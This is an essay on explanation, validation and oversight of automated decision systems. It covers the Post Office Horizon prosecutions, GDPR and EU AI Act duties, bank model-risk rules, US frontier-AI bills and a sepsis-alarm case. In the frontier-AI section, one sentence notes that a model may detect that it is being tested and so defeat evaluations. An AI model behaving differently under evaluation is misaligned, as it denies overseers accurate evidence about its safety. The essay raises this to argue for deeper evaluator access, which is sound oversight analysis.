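Suppose a benefits office uses a system that makes 100,000 decisions and gets 99% of them right. It refuses 20,000 people, and all 1,000 of its mistakes are wrongful refusals. If everyone refused complained, an official who dismissed every complaint unread would be right 95% of the time. The system's record applies equally to all 20,000 people, so nobody can use it to identify the 1,000 who were wrongly refused. Each of them needs information about her own case, such as the income figure the system used, to show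 that its decision was wrong.

Airline passengers also take a small risk with a generally reliable system, but everyone can see when an aircraft has crashed. A wrongful refusal looks just like a correct one, and the institution that made it may have little reason to review it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed most branches. Horizon recorded their transactions and calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they had less, the Post Office generally told them to make up the difference. Some paid out of their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

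Faults in the software could make Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when a screen failed to close. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so her branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* reports that courts convicted an average of six sub-postmasters or staff a year for most of the 1990s. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900, or over 50 a year. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself. Either Horizon had exposed a lot of previously unnoticed theft or it was producing false shortfalls, and the Post Office seems to have assumed the first.

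The Post Office often answered sub-postmasters' complaints by saying that its accounting software, Horizon, was "robust", as Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) notes. Even if Horizon had been robust, that would not have shown that any particular sub-postmaster was a thief. Suppose that in one year the software creates a large false shortfall in 20 of 10,000 branches, and that sub-postmasters steal large sums in another 20. Horizon's accounts are right for 99.8% of branches, but a sub-postmaster with a large shortfall is as likely to be the victim of a bug as a thief.

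Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer or show what was wrong with Horizon, so he lost in 2007. The £321,000 bill for the Post Office's legal costs bankrupted him.

Seema Misra had a lawyer and an expert witness. According to infolaw's *The Post Office Horizon scandal*, her defence asked several times for more information about the system, but the trial went ahead without much of it. In October 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that made some branches' accounts appear to balance when they did not. They noted that it might affect court cases about Horizon's data, but nobody told Misra's defence. The bug was in a newer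 version of the software, so it probably did not cause her losses, but it would still have been a reason to doubt that the evidence from Horizon was reliable.

According to a passage infolaw quotes, each conviction appeared to confirm that Horizon was reliable. The Post Office's record of successful prosecutions was therefore worthless as evidence about the software, much like agreement among experts who have copied one another.

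### What the error records showed

In 2017 a group of 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, began a joint case against the Post Office. Fujitsu kept a Known Error Log, which described faults its staff had found and how to deal with them. It also kept records of how staff had investigated each incident. The Post Office resisted disclosing the log, first questioning whether it existed, then arguing that it was irrelevant and that it belonged to Fujitsu.

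The claimants' computer expert eventually got thousands of these records and used them to trace faults that no sub-postmaster could have found alone. In the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser held that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, "was not remotely robust", and that bugs in that version and its successor had caused false shortfalls. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years they occurred. The first bug listed is the one that staff had discussed before Misra's trial. Fraser also found that Fujitsu employees could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied.

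The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court". In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute. A public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal.

The sub-postmasters needed records of Horizon's failures and somebody on their side who could read them, not an understanding of its code. Fujitsu had these records all along, which makes the case worse than one in which nobody knows why a system fails.

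### The presumption that computers work

The law had made it easier to prosecute them, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If there is, whoever relies on the computer's output has to prove that the computer was working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

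An older law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, did the opposite. It required the prosecution to show that the computer was operating correctly, as *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains. When the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on the rule in 1995, the Post Office's lawyers called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", Computer Weekly reports. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the present rule replaced section 69 in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches.

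Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a witness familiar with a computer's ordinary operation could give the necessary evidence without being an expert. The Post Office could probably have found somebody at Fujitsu to say that Horizon was working. A rule that requires only such an assurance does little to protect a defendant who cannot test it.

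Reform has been slow. In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the ministry proposed to limit any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to leave out evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. This distinction is sensible, because prosecutors might otherwise have to prove that every phone worked. But the ministry classed breathalyser readings as recorded, even though a breathalyser calculates the level of alcohol.

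In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that flaws can be very hard for a lone defendant to detect. She withdrew the amendment and proposed another in March. The second amendment would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

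Lord Arbuthnot supported the change. He said the minister had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. None of these countries' criminal courts had stopped functioning. But he thought the minister wanted to address the problem through court rules instead of legislation, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

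On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. According to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the draft would encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions for admitting evidence. That is a much narrower change than abolishing the presumption that a computer worked correctly. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the part of the rules on hearsay, for which the draft was intended. The presumption has therefore survived both amendments and that round of rule changes.

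The committee's worry about cost is reasonable, but the March amendment largely avoided it by requiring proof only when there was a reasonable challenge. A harder problem is how a defendant could mount such a challenge. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. A duty to hand over error logs whenever a defendant seriously disputes a system's output would help, whichever side had the burden of proof.

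### Explanations for acting on one's own behalf

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues more generally that people have a moral right to explanations from the institutions that make important decisions about them. She bases this right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to represent their interests and values to those institutions and pursue them effectively.

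People are owed knowledge of the rules partly so that they can plan around them. A student who knows that a university requires chemistry can take chemistry, and a borrower who knows that missed payments matter more than income can pay on time before asking to borrow more. After a decision, people also need to be able to find mistakes, object to unfair rules and hold somebody responsible. Vredenburgh wants explanations of the rules behind a decision, including the supposed justification for those rules. A person can use such an explanation without following the computation.

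In 2016, a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an excellent record, after a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on the questionnaire behind his score. But the company that made COMPAS kept secret how it weighted the answers, so he could not tell how much the error had affected his score.

Vredenburgh's argument applies even to accurate systems. If COMPAS had been right about 99% of prisoners, Rodríguez would still have had an interest in correcting the answer. The argument also holds even if explanations do not improve everybody's decisions. The experiments described earlier mostly measured how well users judged a system's advice, whereas a person challenging a decision about herself has a stronger motive to check the explanation and often knows facts about her life that the system lacks.

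### Would accuracy and appeal serve people better?

The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale had already warned in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to explanation might put the burden on individuals who lack the time and knowledge to use it, and could give institutions an excuse not to fix their systems.

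The benefits office shows how strong this concern is. Suppose good explanations would let 300 of the 1,000 people win their appeals, while spending the same money on the system would raise its accuracy from 99% to 99.5%. The better system would spare 500 people a wrong decision, including many who would never have complained. People who are ill, frightened or bad at filling in forms are probably the least able to argue their own case, so a right they must exercise on their own may help them least.

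A good appeal does not always require an explanation. If the law defines who is eligible for a benefit, an independent official can review the person's documents and decide again without knowing why the system refused. This may be better than explaining the first decision, because seeing the system's reasons could sway the reviewer. An office should also correct errors that affect people who have not appealed. Once it finds that a fault affected one person, it can search its records for others, as the Post Office and Fujitsu could have done for the branches affected by each bug.

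But the independent official needs some other way to know the right answer, and often there is none when a system makes a prediction. A woman refused a loan cannot show that she would have repaid it, and a prisoner denied parole cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble. They can only dispute whether the information the system used was correct or whether it was fair and sensible to use it, so they need to know what it was. Even an accurate prediction can rest on something an institution should not hold against anyone, such as a neighbour's debts.

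Accuracy, appeal and explanation therefore protect people against different things. When money is short, it seems right to spend it first on accuracy and on appeals that do not require legal skill. But this does not justify an institution in withholding reasons it already has or could obtain cheaply.

### Is it fair to ask more of machines than of people?

Human officials also make mistakes, and their explanations may be unreliable. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. About 40% picked the pair on the far right, and 12% the pair on the far left. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, but nobody mentioned position.

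Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, conclude that critics often hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime, and nobody asks for a description of the judge's brain. A higher court decides whether those reasons are good.

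Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. A physical explanation of a chess computer would describe its circuits, and a design explanation would describe its program. An intentional explanation would be that it moved its queen because it wanted to protect its king. People normally give one another intentional explanations, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should generally have to provide the same kind. On this view, a lender's system should cite the applicant's debts, not list millions of weights.

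Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend a double standard for explaining human and machine decisions in some situations, particularly automated transport. An explanation in terms of beliefs and goals may not be enough for a machine. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, learning that the car "thought" the road was clear is not much use. Investigators need to know what in its design led to the mistake to tell when it might happen again and how to prevent it.

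People already know a lot about how other people go wrong. A reviewer knows that a tired judge may be careless, and can ask what the judge would have done if a fact had been different. People generally know less about how machines go wrong, and machines' mistakes can be very strange. A machine may also apply the same mistake to everyone. If 100 officials each decide 1,000 cases, one official's odd prejudice affects at most 1,000 people, but a single system that decides all 100,000 can apply its flaw to every one of them. But a machine can also be more open to inspection, since investigators can rerun it with one fact changed.

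The two sides disagree less than they seem to once we ask who the explanation is for. The cyclist's family and the refused borrower mostly need the kind of reasons a good official would give. Investigators and auditors may need much more information about a machine than they could ever get from a person. Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unreasonable to ban an accurate system merely because its reasons are as hard to see as a person's. But their comparison should not lower the standard to what human officials often provide in practice, which may be a form letter.

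### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes by itself if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises. When a company relies on a contract or consent, people can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 does not mention explanations, and lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

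The EU's Court of Justice clarified what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her unable to afford it. When she asked why, the information she received suggested her credit was good.

The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

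For example, suppose a lender accepts applicants who score at least 480, and uses the formula

score = 350 + 4 × (income in thousands of euros) + 5 × (years at current address) − 40 × (missed payments).

An applicant with an income of €30,000, four years at her address and one missed payment on record scores 350 + 120 + 20 − 40 = 450. The lender could tell her that it refused her because of the missed payment, without which she would have scored 490 and been accepted. If the record is wrong and she has never missed a payment, she then knows what to dispute. Many people could work this out themselves from such a short formula, but real formulas may combine hundreds of facts.

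The ruling therefore requires an intelligible account, not the internals. But someone may have to see the internals to check that the account describes what the system actually did. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a good arrangement because it lets those who can judge the details see them without requiring the company to publish them.

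Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that also places [wider duties on the makers and users of AI], covers some decisions that people make with AI's help. It applies to most of the uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and education, when a decision seriously affects someone who thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so this too is a right to an explanation they can understand. An employer could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager make the final decision. Article 86 fills that gap, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

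American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, entitles people refused credit to the specific reasons. Under its implementing regulation, a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The lender must give the main reasons it actually used, but the official commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Of these rules, this one requires the least explanation of how the system works. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets people see their credit files and dispute errors in them, which makes the reasons more useful.

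None of these rules normally entitles a person to a list of the system's known faults. An explanation the person could understand would have been enough in Dalmellington, where a list of four identical deliveries would have revealed the error. It would not have been enough for a sub-postmaster whose accounts looked normal but were wrong because of a bug that had also affected 60 other branches. Only someone who could compare the branches or read the error log could have found the bug.

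## Should oversight rules require explanations or proof of soundness?

An explanation may help a borrower dispute one decision, but a regulator has to decide whether anyone may use the system, often before it has made any decisions. Regulators can require that people be able to follow how the system works, or that it come with explanations of its outputs. They can require its maker to validate it by measuring how well it performs, or to give an independent checker an argument and evidence that it is sound, as in a safety case.

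| Requirement | Flaw it catches best | Main cost | How to meet it only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable system | A bad rule that an expert would recognise, such as the one about asthma | Accuracy, for some tasks | Publish a readable formula whose inputs are scores from opaque models |
| Explanations | A wrong fact about one case | Users' time and misplaced trust | Generate plausible reasons that have little to do with the output |
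| Validated performance | Frequent errors in the conditions tested | Trials, and delay to useful systems | Test on old or easy cases |
| Argument and evidence for a checker | An untested assumption, or evidence about the wrong version | Skilled checkers and deep access | Write a long document that nobody reads critically |

One way to compare these requirements is by how likely a flawed system is to meet them. Explanations do worst by this standard, because software can produce one for any output of any system. A flawed system is much less likely to pass a good trial. Interpretability only helps if someone competent reads the model, and the reliability of an argument for soundness depends on the competence of whoever checks it.

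### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones. The explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. A simpler model that always agreed with the opaque one could replace it. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are.

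Rudin also doubts that opaque models are much more accurate. On data from Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted who would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, the secret program that rated Glenn Rodríguez. She thinks that when many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be readable.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues for the same policy with an example from the 2018 California wildfires. Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's secret model, which reportedly rated the air as good in places where ash was covering people's cars. People noticed this serious failure because the ratings did not match what they could see. The example therefore supports requiring validation at least as much as requiring readable models.

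Rudin suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are.

The best objection to a general requirement for readable models is that some tasks have no good one, so the requirement would deprive people of useful systems. Rudin's rule mostly avoids this, because it applies only when the readable model is just as good. But a company that wants to sell an opaque model has little reason to look hard for a readable alternative, and could meet the milder rule by building a poor one. It would be better to have someone else build the alternative or, where privacy allows, to publish the data for a competition.

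### Does being readable cost accuracy?

How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model seems to depend mainly on the data. The loss is often small for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, temperature and income. The readable pneumonia model, for instance, was about as accurate as the best neural network from the 1990s. Opaque models probably have a larger advantage for images and genetic sequences, where a model must combine a huge number of inputs. Nobody has built a readable model that can do most of what a large language model does.

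Banking regulators disagree about how much performance models lose when they must be explainable. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite a European Banking Authority report that describes a trade-off between explainability and performance, and a Canadian report that questions whether complex models always predict better. They also mention a proposal to restrict a credit model's logic during training to make it both more accurate and easier to interpret.

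A rule against opaque models might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in lending but a lot in radiology. This is a reason to set the requirement task by task, and to ask for a measured comparison instead of assuming that there is or isn't a trade-off.

### The case for testing instead

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, agree with Rudin that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute for being able to read it. They say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding". But they think health regulators should usually allow opaque models and focus on whether these are safe and effective in the hands of their intended users. For higher-risk devices, this means more well-designed clinical trials.

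They give several reasons not to demand explanations. Changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation. When a system has several opaque parts, accident investigators may have to piece together several partial explanations, none of which necessarily reflects what happened. Strictly requiring explanations would also exclude accurate models that are hard to approximate. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing how the trials worked, because they know the regulator approved the drugs and other experts have examined them.

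Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. For example, a hospital with too few dialysis machines might use predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets one. They think the hospital should use a readable model, even if it is less accurate, so that everyone can know the procedure and the reasons for it in advance.

The strongest reply is that regulators may stop requiring explanations without requiring trials instead, which would leave patients with neither safeguard. Babic and colleagues themselves report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most medical AI devices by a route that does not usually require a clinical trial.

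Another reply is that a trial measures average results for one version in certain hospitals. It might miss a shortcut like the markers on the chest X-rays, or reveal it only after patients had suffered. Explanations can help investigators find such a shortcut sooner, which is a reason to give explanations to investigators but not to require one for every doctor. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers may find explanations useful for generating hypotheses to test. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds, which could have confirmed the asthma problem.

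### What the EU's AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, which cover high-risk systems, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review's examples are credit assessment for the listed uses and medical devices for the products.

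Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. This gives companies a reason to release a system early and then change it as little as possible, which could discourage improvements as well as careless updates.

Article 13 covers what the maker must tell the deployer (the organization that uses the system), and nearly all of it is overview knowledge. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state its purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate, and the maintenance it needs. They must also describe any changes the maker had planned when it first had the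 system assessed.

The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". They must also give its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The second qualification seems more worrying, because a patient with a rare blood disorder needs the figure for people like her, while a maker may prefer to publish only the average.

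Recital 72, part of the act's introduction, goes further than the article, saying that the design should enable deployers to understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so it is doubtful that a hospital could insist on an explanation of the system's internal workings.

### What must a human overseer understand?

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, ignore or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

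An overseer can do all this without knowing how the system produces its results, but needs to know how it normally behaves. Suppose a system that screens job applicants usually rejects 95% of them, and one day it rejects 99.9%. A recruiter who knows the usual figure will suspect a fault, even with no idea what caused it. Someone who understands the system's internals then has to find the cause.

Overseers also need information that the system has not filtered. If the system screens 1,000 applicants and the recruiter sees only the 50 it recommends, she can catch bad recommendations but not wrongful rejections, even if the system explains every recommendation. If 38 of the 950 rejections are wrong, reading 50 rejected applications chosen at random gives her about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 38.

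Stopping a system takes knowledge too. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew which switches would cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but could not then move the stabiliser by hand. An overseer therefore needs to know what will happen after the system stops, who will take over its work, and whether they can do it in time. Makers do need to understand the internals, because they have to design and test a stop procedure that accounts for these things.

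For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. The second check adds little if the second person defers to the first.

The July amendments weakened a related duty. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. An organization could perhaps comply by offering a short general course, which would not teach an overseer how a particular system fails.

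### Bank rules

American bank regulators rely mainly on validation and independent criticism. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to examine a model's design, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. It also recommends "effective challenge", which is criticism by independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed.

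The guidance suggests examining the theory behind some models, but says that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. Interpretability is therefore one possible kind of evidence, not a requirement for using a model. A bank that buys a model may not receive its code, but the guidance still recommends learning about the model's design and data and checking its results.

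However, the guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It mainly covers banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the models that are hardest to understand, because they are new and changing quickly. The consultancy KPMG reports that the agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including these.

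Rules elsewhere differ, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues show in a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements that does not give its official view. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must fully understand a model it buys before treating it as fit for purpose. Japan's guidance accepts that a bank may have to validate such a model with the best information available. In a 2024 British survey, half of the firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. The Emirati rule would therefore exclude many systems if regulators enforced it strictly, or lead banks to claim more understanding than they have.

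Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in which regulators would set explainability standards according to the risk and ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A model that fell slightly short of the standard could receive a waiver if it performed much better than simpler ones and the bank added other safeguards. These might include frequent tests of whether its outputs stay stable, closer human oversight, and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions.

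Another safeguard limits the harm a wrong model can do. Suppose a bank needs €100 million of capital to cover its losses under a standard formula, but only €60 million under its own opaque model. If the regulator sets a floor of 80% of the standard figure, the bank must hold at least €80 million. The regulator does not have to find out why the model gave the lower figure, and an error in it can reduce the bank's required capital by at most €20 million. However, if the model is right, the bank must hold more capital than it needs.

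These safeguards are sensible, but they suit banks better than some other institutions. A bank can hold spare capital to cover losses from a model's mistakes, but a hospital has no comparable reserve for a missed diagnosis.

### Medical-device review

Babic and colleagues describe the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This saves time and money when the devices are alike. But if each new device could be one percentage point less sensitive than the previous one and still count as equivalent, the tenth could be ten points less sensitive than the original. Similarity to an old device is also weak evidence about a new model, since two networks with the same design and data can behave quite differently.

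American law lets explanations replace the regulator's review for some software that advises doctors. Since 2016, such software has not counted as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

The idea is reasonable for a program that reminds a doctor of a published guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline. It would be much riskier for an opaque model that generates a plausible reason for each recommendation. No regulator would have tested the model first, and the experiments on explanations suggest that many doctors would not notice when its reasons were wrong.

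### American proposals for frontier AI

In early December 2026, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Proposed AI laws differ in who tests models and what developers have to show. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would both use independent organizations to test models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

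According to these accounts, the bills mostly require developers to explain how they manage risk, not how a model produces its answers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which a cosponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, has since revised. The original included model cards (short descriptions of a model), risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight.

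It is sensible for oversight rules to emphasise evidence of soundness over explanations, since nobody can yet fully explain how a frontier model works. A law that required a full explanation would either stop development or lead developers to write documents that only looked like explanations. But evaluations can fail too, especially if a model detects that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore need access to the model's internals, its training records and the developer's staff to look for reasons to doubt the results.

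The bills also have to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. If a company needs approval, as under the MONITOR Act, an uncertain result should normally delay the release. If the government has to show that a model is dangerous before it can block it, uncertainty favours the company. For a model that could do catastrophic harm, it seems right to put the burden on the company, which has most of the evidence and profits from the release. This would also delay some harmless models, so the regulator needs enough skilled staff to decide quickly.

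The SAFE AI Act in particular may take effect too slowly. Hashim and colleagues note that it would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to take effect. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Choosing requirements for a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when it predicts sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used alarm, made by the company Epic, on 38,455 stays at a Michigan hospital. The alarm warned staff in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

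A hospital choosing a new alarm should first ask whether a readable model would do. The inputs are mostly vital signs and blood tests, and readable models often perform well on these. Suppose that, with equal numbers of false alarms, an opaque model catches 75 of every 100 cases and a readable one catches 73. The opaque model may still be the worse choice. If it has a one in five chance of a hidden flaw that would make it miss another 15 cases, it would catch 72 on average, while the readable model would still catch 73 if doctors would find and correct such a flaw in it. These figures are guesses, but the hospital can ask its doctors and the alarm's maker to revise them.

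The regulator should require the maker to run a trial in several hospitals, comparing wards with and without the alarm. The trial should measure deaths, how soon patients with sepsis receive treatment, and how many other patients receive antibiotics they don't need. One hospital has too few patients to measure a small change in deaths, and the alarm's accuracy alone does not show whether staff respond to its warnings.

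An independent checker should receive the maker's argument, the evidence and access to the model. The checker can use explanation tools to look for shortcuts. For example, a sepsis alarm's model might have learned that patients whose doctors have just ordered antibiotics often turn out to have sepsis. It would then score well by warning doctors about patients they already suspected. A checker who saw antibiotic orders among the important inputs could ask how many cases the alarm catches before a doctor orders antibiotics.

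The hospital needs to validate the alarm on its own patients. At first, it can record the alarm's warnings without showing them to staff. If it has 3,000 stays a month and 7% involve sepsis, it will see about 200 cases in that time. If the alarm catches 70% of them, the margin of error on that figure is about six percentage points. A hospital a tenth of that size would need ten months for the same precision, so it might pool its results with similar hospitals. Each hospital should repeat the check after an important update.

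Nurses and doctors need to know how often the alarm is right, how many cases it misses and which patients it handles badly, but not the weights of its model. A nurse who knew these figures for the Michigan alarm would examine a flagged patient before assuming sepsis, and would not assume that an unflagged patient was safe. The alarm should also show the recent measurements behind each warning. Nurses can check this explanation quickly, for instance by noticing that a heart rate of 180 came from a loose sensor. Staff also need a plan for watching patients when the alarm is off, because they may have come to depend on it.

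Patients should not have to assess the alarm. If it misses someone, the patient or family should be able to get a record of what it showed and when, and an answer from whoever at the hospital decided to rely on it.
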